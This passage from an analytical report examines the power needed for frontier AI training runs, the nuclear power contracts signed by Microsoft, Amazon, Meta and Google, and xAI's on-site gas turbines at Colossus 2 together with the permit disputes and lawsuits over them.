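According to backslashN, McCandlish confirmed that the 10²⁶ figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks and learns from the results. Reinforcement learning therefore cannot explain the gap for the released models, but it could make future runs much larger. EPRI cites a claim by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that companies were rapidly scaling up this kind of training and might need millions of chips for it.

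Reinforcement learning has already produced large gains without better pretraining. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. On the same index, OpenAI's o3 scored 149 and GPT-4.5 scored 137, although GPT-4.5 had the better pretraining result. Anthropic tested the models under different settings, so small differences in score may mean little.

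Anthropic's statement about gigawatts was also a prediction, made in a post that called for faster permits and grid connections. A gigawatt of the New Mexico hardware could complete 9 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days. If a developer's runs started at 10²⁶ operations and grew by a factor of 4.2 each year, they would take a little over three years to reach that size. "Soon" is therefore hard to justify for a typical Claude model's final run, but more plausible for all the computing that goes into developing a model, or for a few exceptionally large runs.

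### How developers divide their computing

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the AI industry divided its power about equally among training, experiments and inference (running finished models for users). The split varies by developer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) found that OpenAI split its 2025 computing roughly evenly between inference and research and development, which includes training. In 2024, research and development took the larger share, and most of that went to experiments, not final training runs. At Anthropic, research and training accounted for most computing costs in 2025.

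OpenAI had about 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. If half of that, about 950 megawatts, went to research and development, and experiments again took more than half of the research and development share, less than 475 megawatts remained for final training runs, possibly shared between several models.

The split between training and inference may not change much as the companies grow. EPRI cites a simplified model in which a developer does best by spending about the same amount on each, because a better-trained model needs less computing to give equally good answers. A developer could still move chips from inference to training for a few months, though its service might slow or it might lose sales.

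A developer cannot move all the chips that run its models. Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, and the developers may have no control over those chips. Epoch AI estimates that this use accounted for roughly 10% of the computing behind Anthropic's models in 2025.

### Three thresholds

The power needed for a frontier run depends on whether the model exists now or is one that companies may train in a few years. Three thresholds, all in IT power, cover the main possibilities. The operation counts assume a 90-day run in 16-bit precision at 40% utilization, and that New Mexico's 16-bit speed is half its 8-bit speed.

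| Threshold | IT power | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Current run | 150 MW | 5.7 × 10²⁶ on the chips at Abilene |
| 1 GW run | 1,000 MW | 3.8 × 10²⁷ on the chips at Abilene, or 9 × 10²⁷ on those planned for New Mexico |
| Multi-gigawatt run around 2028 | 2,000 MW | 1.8 × 10²⁸ on the chips planned for New Mexico |

The first threshold is enough power to repeat the largest known run on current hardware. It is set above the 45 megawatts in the first example because an organization without Anthropic's algorithms would probably need more computing to train an equally good model.

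One gigawatt is roughly the capacity of the largest sites in late 2026 and near the lower end of EPRI's forecast for a single training run in 2028. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, projects up to 1 gigawatt at one location by 2028.

Two gigawatts is the smallest whole number consistent with Anthropic's plural "gigawatts". It is slightly above EPRI's range for 2028, which includes cooling. Known training runs have fallen far behind the forecasts, so the figure is better used to test what companies could do than to predict what they will do.

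A company might not need all the power for a training run in one place. Google DeepMind has trained models across several campuses, and EPRI reports that developers have synchronized training between data centers 15 to 50 miles apart. The company's other uses for its chips may be a bigger constraint. If it uses a third of its capacity for training, it needs about 3 gigawatts in total to support a 1-gigawatt run without taking chips away from experiments or users.

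## Nuclear power contracts of Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google

Between September 2024 and October 2026, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google signed agreements covering about 10 gigawatts of nuclear output. About half comes from reactors that were already running. For the rest, power companies still have to restart, upgrade or build reactors, and only 835 megawatts of that new supply has a delivery date before 2028. These figures measure electricity supply and do not count toward a company's data center capacity.

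### What a power purchase agreement provides

A power purchase agreement (PPA) is a long-term contract, often for 20 years, to buy a power plant's output. The buyer knows what it will pay and has a claim on a certain amount of electricity. The owner can count on the income, which makes it easier to borrow for repairs or construction.

Some PPAs are purely financial. Suppose a data center company and a reactor's owner agree on $80 per megawatt-hour. The owner sells its electricity on the open market, and the company buys its own supply there too. If the market price is $50, the company pays the owner the $30 difference, and if it is $100, the owner pays the company $20. Both end up with roughly the agreed price, even if the reactor is hundreds of miles from the data center.

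Other PPAs cover physical delivery, but the electricity usually still travels through the shared grid. Under one such PPA, for the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania, Talen feeds the reactors' output into the grid and acts as Amazon's retail supplier, while the local utility, PPL, delivers the electricity (Talen Energy, 2025). If a reactor shuts down for refueling, other plants on the grid can keep Amazon's servers running. However, Amazon still needs a grid connection at each data center, and a PPA does not help a company that is waiting for a substation or a transmission line.

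A megawatt of nuclear output also differs from a megawatt of data center capacity. The reactor that Microsoft is paying to restart ran at full capacity 96.3% of the time in its last year. At that rate, its 835 megawatts would average about 800 over a year. Large AI sites use 60 to 80% of their capacity on average, so the reactor could match the yearly consumption of a campus with 1.0 to 1.3 gigawatts of facility power. However, other plants would have to cover part of the load whenever the campus ran at its peak.

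How soon a contract leads to electricity depends mostly on the state of the reactor. An operating plant can start supplying a new buyer almost immediately, though its electricity previously went to other customers. Restarting a closed reactor takes about three years. Owners can also increase an operating reactor's output by improving its equipment, called an uprate. Some contracts cover unbuilt reactors, which use designs with little or no commercial operating history. The first of these are due around 2030.

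### Microsoft and the restart at Three Mile Island

In September 2024, Constellation, the largest nuclear operator in the United States, announced that it would restart Unit 1 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and that Microsoft would buy the electricity for 20 years (Constellation, 2024). Constellation renamed the plant the Crane Clean Energy Center. The contract covers about 835 megawatts and was the largest power purchase agreement Constellation had ever signed. Unit 1's owner had closed it in September 2019 because it was not profitable. The plant's other reactor, Unit 2, partly melted down in 1979 and never ran again.

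Microsoft agreed to buy the reactor's energy as part of its goal to match the power its data centers use on the PJM grid with carbon-free electricity. It will not get a direct line from the reactor to a data center. The long-term contract gives Constellation a reason to spend money on a closed plant.

The restart involves restoring the turbine, generator, main transformer, and cooling and control systems. Industrial Info Resources' *Constellation's Deal with Google to Boost Nuclear Capacity* puts spending on the restart at about $1.6 billion. In November 2025, Constellation obtained a $1 billion loan from the US Department of Energy, enough to cover over 60% of that sum (Constellation, 2025). The loan costs Constellation less than other financing would, and it exposes the federal government to part of the risk in a project whose main customer is one of the world's richest companies.

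Constellation first expected the reactor to be running in 2028 and later moved the date to 2027. Constellation's *Central Pennsylvania Rallies in Support of the Crane Clean Energy Center* lists staffing at 64% of the planned workforce. Staffing later rose to more than 80% in November 2025, with over 500 employees.

The plant also needs permission to deliver its full output to the grid. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate electricity markets, allowed Constellation to transfer 760 megawatts of capacity interconnection rights to Crane from a plant in Philadelphia, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026). These rights let a plant sell a guaranteed amount of capacity to the grid at times of high demand. The transfer is a shortcut to permission for about 91% of Crane's output.

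Safety approval comes from a different agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the NRC's environmental assessment, finished in September, found no significant impact. Constellation had also applied for an exemption and three license amendments that would allow the reactor to run again. The company told the outlet the restart was ahead of schedule. *Three Mile Island restart closes in on NRC approval* (Acharya, 2026) also gives the goal as before the end of 2027. The date is credible, given the progress on staffing, grid rights and the environmental review, but it is still the company's own estimate.

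The applications would allow Crane to operate only until April 19, 2034, when its old license was due to expire, but Microsoft's 20-year contract would run until 2047 if deliveries start in 2027. Constellation plans to seek a separate extension to at least 2054. Without one, Microsoft would receive only about seven years of electricity.

### Amazon at Susquehanna

Amazon originally wanted a more direct supply. Talen owns 90% of the Susquehanna plant, whose two reactors can produce 2,520 megawatts, and had developed the Cumulus data center campus next to it. In March 2024 Talen announced the sale of the campus to Amazon for $650 million. World Nuclear News' *Regulator rejects amended Susquehanna power agreement* (2024) describes it as a 960-megawatt campus that was directly connected to the plant.

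A customer with such a connection is behind the meter, meaning its electricity doesn't pass through the public grid. The arrangement was attractive because it seemed faster than connecting to the grid. *FERC ER24-2172*, an annotated guide to the case, describes a widespread belief in 2024 that large technology companies had found a way to avoid waiting years for grid connections.

Direct supply could also reduce a data center's bills. Grid customers in PJM pay transmission charges based on their demand during the local yearly peak. Under the proposed terms at Susquehanna, Amazon's load would not count as grid demand. The utility groups Exelon and American Electric Power (AEP) objected and estimated that other customers could pay up to $140 million more a year as a result.

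A smaller connection already had approval, so the dispute concerned the connection's size and terms. FERC's *Order Rejecting Amendments to Interconnection Service Agreement* (2024) states that in 2023 FERC accepted an agreement letting Susquehanna connect up to 150 megawatts of data center load behind each reactor, or 300 in total. In June 2024 PJM asked FERC to approve 480 megawatts. PJM had found that this amount would not materially affect the transmission system, but that anything larger would require upgrades. Talen's subsidiary could supply the full 960 megawatts only after resolving the effects on the transmission system.

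The agreement also required protective equipment to disconnect the data center if the plant stopped producing, so that the data center would not draw grid power without permission. If one reactor failed, switching the data center to the other required approval from PJM and could require Susquehanna to buy replacement capacity.

FERC rejected the larger agreement on November 1, 2024, by two votes to one. Two other commissioners did not take part, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Rejects Co-Located Load Increase Proposal at Nuclear Facility* (2024). The grounds were narrow and concerned the standard contract under which power plants connect in PJM. A grid operator that wants different terms faces what FERC calls a "high burden" to show that they are necessary, for instance because of an unusual reliability problem or a new legal question.

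FERC found that PJM had not shown this. In a passage quoted by the American Public Power Association, the commission noted that other companies wanted similar arrangements, so several of the terms did not address anything unique to Susquehanna. FERC's chairman, Willie Phillips, dissented. He considered the arrangement the first of its kind and would have approved it with regular reporting to the commission. He called the refusal "a step backward for both electric reliability and national security".

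FERC's majority had a good reason to avoid setting policy through one contract, since dozens of plants could have asked for the same terms, but its decision left those plants without clear rules. In April 2025 FERC upheld the refusal and clarified that other companies could still propose nonstandard agreements, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Again Rejects Co-Located Load Increase Proposal at Nuclear Facility* (2025). Talen's subsidiary also challenged the refusal in a federal appeals court, in *Susquehanna Nuclear, LLC v. FERC*.

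In June 2025, before the court had ruled, Talen and Amazon signed a new PPA for 1,920 megawatts, twice the planned size of the Cumulus campus, with delivery through the grid. Talen believed this design did not need FERC's approval, according to Utility Dive. The existing 300-megawatt arrangement was due to switch to grid delivery in spring 2026, after PPL had changed its transmission lines. Amazon can use the electricity at the campus next to the plant or at other sites in Pennsylvania, where it plans to spend about $20 billion on data centers.

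Amazon's contract calls for 840 to 1,200 megawatts in 2029 and 1,680 to 1,920 megawatts in 2032, and it runs through 2042. At a PUE of 1.2, the contract would support at most 1 gigawatt of IT power in 2029 and about 1.6 gigawatts at the full 1,920 megawatts. The full amount could power a 1-gigawatt training run if the chips were close enough together or could work across several sites.

Amazon appears to be paying Talen well above production cost for a 17-year supply of electricity from the Susquehanna nuclear plant. Talen expects about $18 billion of revenue over the life of the contract. If deliveries grow steadily until 2032, that comes to roughly $80 per megawatt-hour, more than three times the plant's 2024 production cost of under $24.

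FERC later changed the rules that had blocked the first plan. In December 2025 it found that PJM's existing terms for data centers beside power plants were unjust and unreasonable because they were unclear and inconsistent. It ordered PJM to offer new types of transmission service, including some for customers that agree to limit how much power they draw from the grid. Future buyers may therefore find it easier to get power directly from a neighboring plant, but they will have to pay for the grid services they use.

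In October 2024 Amazon also led a $500 million investment in X-energy, a reactor developer, and agreed to fund early work on four small reactors in Washington State with a total output of 320 megawatts. Amazon has the right to buy their electricity, which is due in the 2030s. Under its agreement with Talen, it also plans to explore small reactors and uprates in Pennsylvania. None of this is firm enough to count as contracted capacity.

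### Meta's four suppliers

Meta has signed for more nuclear output than any of the other three companies. Its first large contract, in June 2025, was with Constellation for the Clinton plant in Illinois. World Nuclear News' *Meta, Constellation sign 20-year clean power deal* reports that Meta will buy output for 20 years from June 2027 and that an uprate will add 30 megawatts. The total, including the uprate, is about 1,120 megawatts. Clinton will stay connected to the regional grid, so it will not supply a Meta campus directly under this contract.

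The contract starts when an Illinois subsidy that has supported the Clinton plant since 2017 ends. The plant's owner had planned to close it that year because it was losing money, so the state made electricity customers pay for its carbon-free output. Meta's payments will replace the subsidy and support Constellation's effort to extend the plant's license by 20 years.

In January 2026 Meta announced agreements with three more companies, Vistra, Oklo and TerraPower, for up to 6.6 gigawatts by 2035, including options for further reactors. Vistra's portion is the most likely to arrive on time. Meta agreed to buy 2,176 megawatts for 20 years from two of Vistra's operating plants in Ohio, Perry and Davis-Besse, starting in late 2026. Vistra also plans to raise output at those plants and at Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania by a total of 433 megawatts, with the first increase due in 2031 and the last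 in 2034.

Oklo wants to build small reactors with a combined output of 1,200 megawatts in Pike County, Ohio, where OpenAI has leased its largest campus. Meta agreed to pay in advance for some of the electricity to help Oklo finance the first phase, which could start operating in 2030, and Oklo aims to finish the full project by 2034. Oklo had never operated a commercial reactor when it signed the agreement, so these dates are much less certain than those for Vistra's existing plants.

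TerraPower, a company founded by Bill Gates, designs reactors that are cooled with liquid sodium and combined with heat storage. Meta agreed to help fund two units with a total output of 690 megawatts, which could deliver electricity from 2032. It also obtained options on the output of up to six more units, or about 2,100 megawatts, by 2035. These count only as announced capacity because they are options. World Nuclear News reported in a September 2026 headline that the engineering company Bechtel was stepping away from a TerraPower project.

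### Google's restart, uprates and new reactors

Google has focused on electricity that would not otherwise be available. In October 2025 it signed a 25-year agreement with NextEra Energy to support the restart of Duane Arnold, a 615-megawatt reactor in Iowa that closed in 2020. NextEra aims to have it running by the first quarter of 2029. An Iowa power cooperative will buy the output that Google does not take, so Google's share is at most 615 megawatts.

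Two of the three American nuclear restart projects, Crane and Duane Arnold, have contracts with technology companies. They account for 1.45 of the 2.25 gigawatts that Tom's Hardware's *US restarts three shut-down nuclear reactors to feed AI data centers* gives for all three. The other 800 megawatts is Palisades in Michigan, whose owner agreed to sell its output to rural power cooperatives.

In October 2026 Google made its largest nuclear commitment so far, a 20-year power purchase agreement with Constellation for 890 megawatts of added output at 11 reactors in PJM (Patel 2026, *Google Deal Backs 890 MW of Constellation Nuclear Uprates*). Canary Media's *Constellation and Google go in on nuclear uprates* values the deal at $4.3 billion. If the full sum goes into the uprates, they will cost about $4.8 billion per gigawatt, more than twice what Anthropic reportedly paid per gigawatt for gas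 generators. Uprates do not need new sites or burn gas.

The 890 megawatts will probably come online in small steps. An average reactor would gain about 81 megawatts, and owners normally install major equipment during refueling shutdowns, which can be up to two years apart. The NRC must also approve changes to a reactor's licensed power. Most of the added output is therefore unlikely to be available before 2028.

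Google's October 2024 agreement with Kairos Power covers up to 500 megawatts of reactors cooled by molten salt, which Kairos plans to build by 2035. The first 50 megawatts should come from a plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in 2030. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, has signed a PPA to buy that plant's electricity and will supply Google's data centers in the region through its grid. Google has also given early funding to Elementl Power, which is preparing three sites for at least 600 megawatts each. No one is obliged to deliver that capacity to Google, so it counts only as announced.

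### Do these contracts add supply?

The main criticism is that a contract with an operating plant changes who buys its electricity but doesn't increase the supply. Suppose a region has 100 gigawatts of power plants and a peak demand of 95. A company builds a 2-gigawatt data center and signs a PPA with an existing 2-gigawatt nuclear plant. Peak demand rises to 97 gigawatts while supply stays at 100. The nuclear plant's former customers have to buy from other plants, and prices are likely to rise for everyone without a long-term contract.

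This concern led Joseph Bowring, whose company monitors PJM's markets for unfair pricing, to call for a rule requiring new data centers to bring their own new power sources. According to Utility Dive, his company found that expected data center growth had helped raise the cost of one PJM capacity auction by $9.3 billion. In these auctions, power plants are paid to be available when demand is highest, and customers eventually bear the cost.

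The $9.3 billion reflects data center growth in general, not the effect of nuclear PPAs. If Amazon canceled its contract with Talen but kept its Pennsylvania data centers, they would draw just as much electricity from PJM. The criticism is therefore stronger as a response to the claim that a contract with an existing plant offsets a new data center's demand than as an argument that the contract causes shortages.

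Direct supply has the same problem. The Susquehanna agreement reduced one reactor's capacity rights by 148 megawatts to serve the data center, leaving that much less for the rest of the region. Delivery through the grid keeps the capacity available to PJM but adds the data center's demand, so the balance between supply and demand is about the same in both cases. The two arrangements differ in who pays for transmission and backup. PPL's president argued in Talen's announcement that large customers connected to the grid lower other customers' transmission bills because they pay a substantial share of the charges.

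The argument that the companies' money keeps old reactors open has some force for Clinton but is hard to accept for Susquehanna. Clinton nearly closed once and was about to lose its state subsidy, though higher electricity prices and a federal tax credit might have kept it running without Meta. Susquehanna produced electricity for under $24 per megawatt-hour, and its two reactors were already licensed until 2042 and 2044. Amazon's contract ends in 2042, so it does not pay to run the reactors beyond their current licenses. Talen said the deal would reduce its reliance on the federal tax credit, which could save taxpayers money but does not produce extra electricity.

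Restarting a closed reactor adds much more to the electricity supply than contracting with one that is already running. The Crane plant had produced no electricity since 2019 when Microsoft's contract was announced, and Constellation credits that contract with making the restart possible. Bobby Hollis, Microsoft's vice president for energy, called the result a "significant supply of new, reliable, carbon-free electricity". However, Crane is receiving 760 megawatts of capacity rights from another plant, which can no longer use them. The gain in capacity available to PJM at peak times may therefore be smaller than Crane's 835 megawatts, even if the region gains all the electricity that Crane generates.

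Uprates also add supply, but their main weakness is timing. Meta starts buying power from Vistra's existing plants in late 2026, but the first added capacity won't arrive until 2031. A data center that opens before then will depend on other plants available to the grid. The potential of uprates is also limited, because each reactor can gain only a fraction of its existing output. Canary Media argues that the United States will also need restarts and new reactors.

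Howland (2026), in *Existing power plants are ‘bedrock’ in supplying data centers*, reports that Constellation's chief executive, Joe Dominguez, defended the use of operating plants to supply data centers. Three months later, Martucci (2026), in *Constellation pursues hybrid capacity contracts alongside nuclear uprates*, described a new Constellation product that combines existing nuclear output with batteries, new generation and payments to customers who reduce their demand. This suggests that Constellation sees a market for contracts that come with new capacity, whether buyers want it for their reputation or because they expect regulators to require it.

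### Megawatts by source and date

The table includes signed agreements and leaves out options, such as TerraPower's six additional units and Amazon's reactors in Washington State. It counts a plant's existing output as arriving before 2028 if deliveries to the buyer are due to start by then. For Amazon, it counts only the 300 megawatts of the original arrangement as arriving before 2028. The Google and Clinton uprates are in the later column because neither has a confirmed date before 2028.

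| Source of electricity | Agreements | Before 2028 | 2028 or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing output | Amazon–Talen, Meta–Constellation, Meta–Vistra | About 3,566 MW | 1,620 MW |
| Restarted reactors | Microsoft–Constellation, Google–NextEra | 835 MW | Up to 615 MW |
| Added output at operating reactors | Google–Constellation, Meta–Vistra, Meta–Constellation | 0 MW | 1,353 MW |
| Reactors not yet built | Meta–Oklo, Meta–TerraPower, Google–Kairos | 0 MW | Up to 2,390 MW |
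| Total | | About 4,401 MW | Up to 5,978 MW |

Crane accounts for 19% of the nuclear output due before 2028 and is the only new supply in that period. If its restart is delayed by a year, all the nuclear power these companies receive before 2028 will come from plants that were already running when they signed their contracts.

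## On-site gas power: xAI in Memphis and Southaven

Nuclear contracts will bring little new electricity before 2028, so some AI companies have turned to gas to get power sooner. Elon Musk's xAI is the most extreme case. It installed dozens of gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, just south of Memphis. By July 2026 they had a combined capacity of about 1,775 megawatts, more than twice the output of the reactor Microsoft is helping to restart. The turbines supply Colossus 2, a data center across the state line in Tennessee where xAI trains its Grok models.

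xAI started the turbines without air permits, and a lawsuit over them was still under way in late 2026. By then xAI belonged to SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which bought it in February 2026 and runs it as SpaceXAI.

### Why companies generate their own power

A utility may need years to build the lines and substations for a gigawatt-scale customer. Generating power behind the meter avoids that wait. Gaffney reports in *SpaceXAI's Colossus data center is fueling a massive backlash* that xAI brought in portable turbines because the grid could not supply enough electricity on the company's schedule.

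Gaffney cites an estimate by the energy data firm Cleanview that AI data centers can earn $10 million to $12 million per megawatt a year. At that rate, opening a one-gigawatt site a year early would bring in $10 billion to $12 billion. Bernstein estimates that a year's electricity costs $1.3 billion. Even if on-site generation doubled that cost, the increase would be only 11 to 13% of the added revenue.

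On-site power is often inefficient because portable turbines are normally simple-cycle machines, which burn gas to spin a generator and release the hot exhaust. A combined-cycle plant uses that exhaust to make steam for a second turbine, so it gets more electricity from the same gas. It also pollutes less per unit of electricity, according to Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026). However, it takes much longer to build.

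The owner also has to arrange a gas supply and pay for spare generators. The noise and exhaust mostly affect the neighbors, because a plant beside a data center is often closer to homes than a conventional power station.

### Spare turbines and batteries

A site that runs only on its own turbines needs spares. Suppose such a site uses 30-megawatt turbines, about the average size of the permanent ones planned for Southaven, and must have 1,000 megawatts at all times. It needs 34 turbines running. If each is out of service 5% of the time, at random, a site with exactly 34 would have all of them available only 17% of the time. With 41 turbines, or 1,230 megawatts of installed capacity, at least 34 would be available for all but about seven hours a year.

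Even that may not be enough, because a fault in the gas pipeline could stop all the turbines at once. Turbines also produce less power in hot weather, when cooling equipment needs the most power. The capacity of an on-site plant is therefore a poor measure of the size of the data center it supplies.

Training can also make power demand swing quickly. Thousands of chips compute the same step together, then pause to exchange results, so the cluster's power draw can drop and recover within seconds. A gas turbine is a heavy spinning machine that cannot change its output that fast. If demand falls suddenly, the turbine speeds up, and protective equipment may shut it down.

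Batteries absorb these swings. If a cluster's demand drops from 1,000 to 600 megawatts for two seconds, the batteries can take in the surplus 400 megawatts and release the energy when demand recovers, so the turbines keep running steadily. The surplus is only about 0.2 megawatt-hours, but the batteries need a much larger capacity because it limits how fast they can charge. A battery that needs four hours to charge fully would have to hold 1,600 megawatt-hours to absorb 400 megawatts.

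xAI's battery is bigger than that. Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center* found 720 Tesla Megapacks, each a large battery unit, in a satellite image from July 2026. Company and utility executives called it the biggest battery in the country. Faisal (2026), in *SpaceX's Colossus 2 Is Plugging Into the TVA Grid*, puts its capacity at about 3.3 gigawatt-hours. That could run a site drawing 1.2 gigawatts for almost three hours, long enough to cover many turbine failures. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported in November that xAI was installing 5.9 gigawatt-hours.

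### Colossus 1 in Memphis

xAI first used this approach at Colossus 1, in southwest Memphis. The data center started operating in mid-2024 with a grid connection of only 8 megawatts and about a dozen gas turbines, according to Latitude Media. Eight megawatts can run roughly 4,000 H100s, including their cooling. Colossus 1 grew to 100,000 chips, and xAI installed at least 20 more turbines in 2025 to power them.

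xAI had the data center running in 122 days. Michael Thomas, Cleanview's chief executive, told Latitude Media that this speed shocked the industry and that other data center companies began pressing their contractors to work much faster. He also called xAI's method the worst for the environment.

xAI ran more than 30 temporary turbines at Colossus 1 under a 364-day rule. In July 2025 the county health department permitted 15 permanent ones. The civil rights group NAACP and the environmental group Young, Gifted & Green appealed, but the county's air pollution board upheld the permit by six votes to one that December, according to the Tri-State Defender, a Memphis newspaper. By then xAI was using the same method on a much larger scale a few miles away.

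### Colossus 2 and the turbines in Southaven

Colossus 2 is on Tulane Road in Memphis, Tennessee, but its main power plant, which burns gas, is across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Mississippi's regulators therefore decide on the plant's air permits.

Those regulators determined that portable equipment could run for up to a year without an air permit, which allowed xAI to start generating before it had permission for a permanent plant. In January 2026 xAI said it was running 27 turbines without permits, but Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*, describes emails between regulators and xAI's consultants that gave a total of 59, most of them in Southaven. By the end of July the regulators had counted 69 in Southaven alone.

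Those 69 turbines totaled 1,775 megawatts. The average unit was portable, with a capacity of about 26 megawatts, but together they rivaled the largest power plants in Mississippi. A one-year exemption makes sense for a generator at a construction site or after a storm, but at Southaven it covered enough capacity, according to Gaffney, to supply a city more than 60 times Southaven's size.

Residents of Colonial Hills, a neighborhood near the plant, complain of a constant drone that a $7 million sound wall has done little to reduce. Some have sued over the noise in a proposed class action. Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'* reports that the companies have asked the court to dismiss several claims. SpaceX has been trying to buy hundreds of nearby homes, partly to house construction workers.

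The plant can also emit more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, according to Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026). Earthjustice, an environmental law group, represents the NAACP in its lawsuit over the turbines. Nitrogen oxides help form smog, and the Memphis area already fails the federal smog standard.

On July 31, 2026, xAI announced an agreement with the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality to remove all 69 temporary turbines (Nguyen, 2026, *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*). The company said full removal would take a year (Campbell, 2026, *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas*). A month after the announcement, it had shut down 11 of them (Bennett, 2026, *SpaceXAI says 11 turbines shut down at Southaven facility*). Because xAI began installing the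 turbines in August 2025, the agreement lets some run well past the one-year limit if the company removes the oldest ones last.

### The permanent plant

xAI's plan is to replace the temporary turbines with 41 permanent ones, which have a combined capacity of about 1,240 megawatts. Mississippi's permit board approved them on March 10, 2026. In a statement quoted by the Mississippi Free Press (2026), xAI said the permit would "unlock the power needed for the next era of AI innovation" and bring jobs and economic growth to the state.

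Mississippi regulators voted unanimously to approve the Southaven power plant, although no community member spoke in favor of it at the hearing. Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition* reports that, according to xAI's application, the turbines could release more than 6 million tons of greenhouse gases a year and over 1,300 tons of harmful air pollutants.

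The permanent plant should be considerably cleaner than the temporary one. It would emit about one ton of harmful pollutants a year per megawatt. If Earthjustice's figure covers all 1,775 megawatts of temporary turbines, they can emit about 2.8 tons per megawatt of nitrogen oxides alone. The two figures come from opposing sides and may rest on different assumptions.

Opponents still expect the permanent turbines to harm health. The NAACP cites a study that put the damage from their particle pollution at $30 million to $44 million a year. That is less than half a percent of what a gigawatt of AI computing can earn, based on Cleanview's estimate. A company that had to pay for this damage would probably still build the plant, but local residents now bear the cost.

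In its appeal, the NAACP argued that the permit should have required offsets, which are cuts in emissions from other polluters nearby. It said state rules require them because the area fails the smog standard. The permit board rejected the challenge after a hearing on November 9 and 10 (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*), so the 41 turbines kept their permit.

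### The NAACP lawsuit

The NAACP is suing in federal court over the temporary turbines. The case is a citizen suit, which the Clean Air Act allows private groups to bring against companies they accuse of violating it. The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026) dates the NAACP's formal notice to February 13, 2026, and the suit to April 14. In May, the NAACP asked for an emergency order to stop the alleged unpermitted pollution while the case continued.

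The NAACP argues that xAI built a power plant without legally required permits and pollution controls. It wants the court to order controls and impose civil penalties. xAI says the turbines are exempt from permits because they are mobile. It also argued that the NAACP had no right to sue under the act and that such suits are unconstitutional.

In June the Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed. It argued that enforcing the law is the executive branch's responsibility, and that cutting off power to Colossus 2 would threaten AI innovation and national security. In a sworn supporting declaration, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer described Grok as one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national security work. The Pentagon had awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million in 2025.

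The national security argument is weaker than it sounds. Even if the Pentagon needs Grok, it may not need all of Colossus 2, and most of a data center's power may go to training or other customers. Any supplier that became important enough before applying for permits could also use the same argument to protect itself.

Judge Debra Brown ruled on October 19 that the government could join the pollution case against xAI but could not end it on its own authority. The Justice Department then filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the government has that power, according to Moltzen (2026), *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*.

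On October 30 the judge also rejected xAI's request to dismiss the suit. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) quotes her conclusion that the turbines "are not 'mobile sources'" under Mississippi's plan for meeting federal air standards. She held that the NAACP has the right to sue and that citizen suits are constitutional, because the plaintiffs act in their own name to redress harm to themselves.

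The judge has not decided whether xAI broke the law, but her finding on mobile sources undermines the company's main defense. An order to stop the turbines would hurt xAI most while Colossus 2 still depends on them. Once xAI has replaced them, the main risk is financial penalties, which would have to be very large to exceed a year of extra revenue.

### The connection to the Tennessee Valley Authority

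Until late 2026 the grid supplied only a small part of xAI's power. The city utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, delivered less than 160 megawatts to Colossus 1 and 2 combined, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026). MZX Tech, the xAI affiliate that owns the site, requested more than 100 megawatts, and the board of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal utility that supplies the region, approved the request in August.

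On November 29 Musk wrote that SpaceX was connecting Colossus 2 to TVA's grid at 500 kilovolts and that this would provide "almost a gigawatt of additional power". IT之家's *马斯克宣布 SpaceX Colossus 2 数据中心接入美国最大公共电网，新增近 1 吉瓦供电* (2026) reported on December 2 that TVA had since announced the connection. The connection is therefore well supported, but the figure of almost a gigawatt comes from Musk.

The figure is plausible because utilities use 500-kilovolt lines to move very large amounts of power, and a customer that needed only 100 megawatts would not normally connect at that voltage. However, a line's capacity is an upper limit, and TVA may not supply the full amount immediately. Faisal puts Memphis's peak demand at about two gigawatts, so this one customer would add a load about half that size.

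xAI is responsible for building the transmission lines and transformers that serve its load, and it pays a special rate for data centers. This should protect other customers from the direct cost of the connection. It does not create new power plants, so the extra demand could still raise costs across the region.

| Supply for Colossus 2 | Capacity | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary turbines | 1,775 MW in July | xAI must remove all of them, by about mid-2027 |
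| Permanent turbines | About 1,240 MW | Permitted |
| City utility | Under 160 MW in August, shared with Colossus 1 | In service |
| TVA's 500-kilovolt grid | Almost 1,000 MW, according to Musk | Connected, but TVA's share of the load may grow in stages |

Much of the TVA power that Musk called additional will have to replace the temporary turbines. Faisal cites outside estimates of 946 to 1,200 megawatts for Colossus 2's IT power in November. The lower estimate is close to Epoch AI's record for a single site. At a PUE of 1.2, Colossus 2 would need 1,135 to 1,440 megawatts of facility power. The permanent turbines could barely cover the low end of that range, with almost no spare capacity if one broke down.

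xAI started with turbines because the grid was too slow, but it now needs grid power to keep growing. With the grid connection, the site would have about 2,240 megawatts once the temporary turbines are gone, roughly 500 megawatts more than the turbines provided in July. xAI plans to keep the gas plant as the main source of power and gradually increase the grid's share.

### SpaceX's targets for 2027

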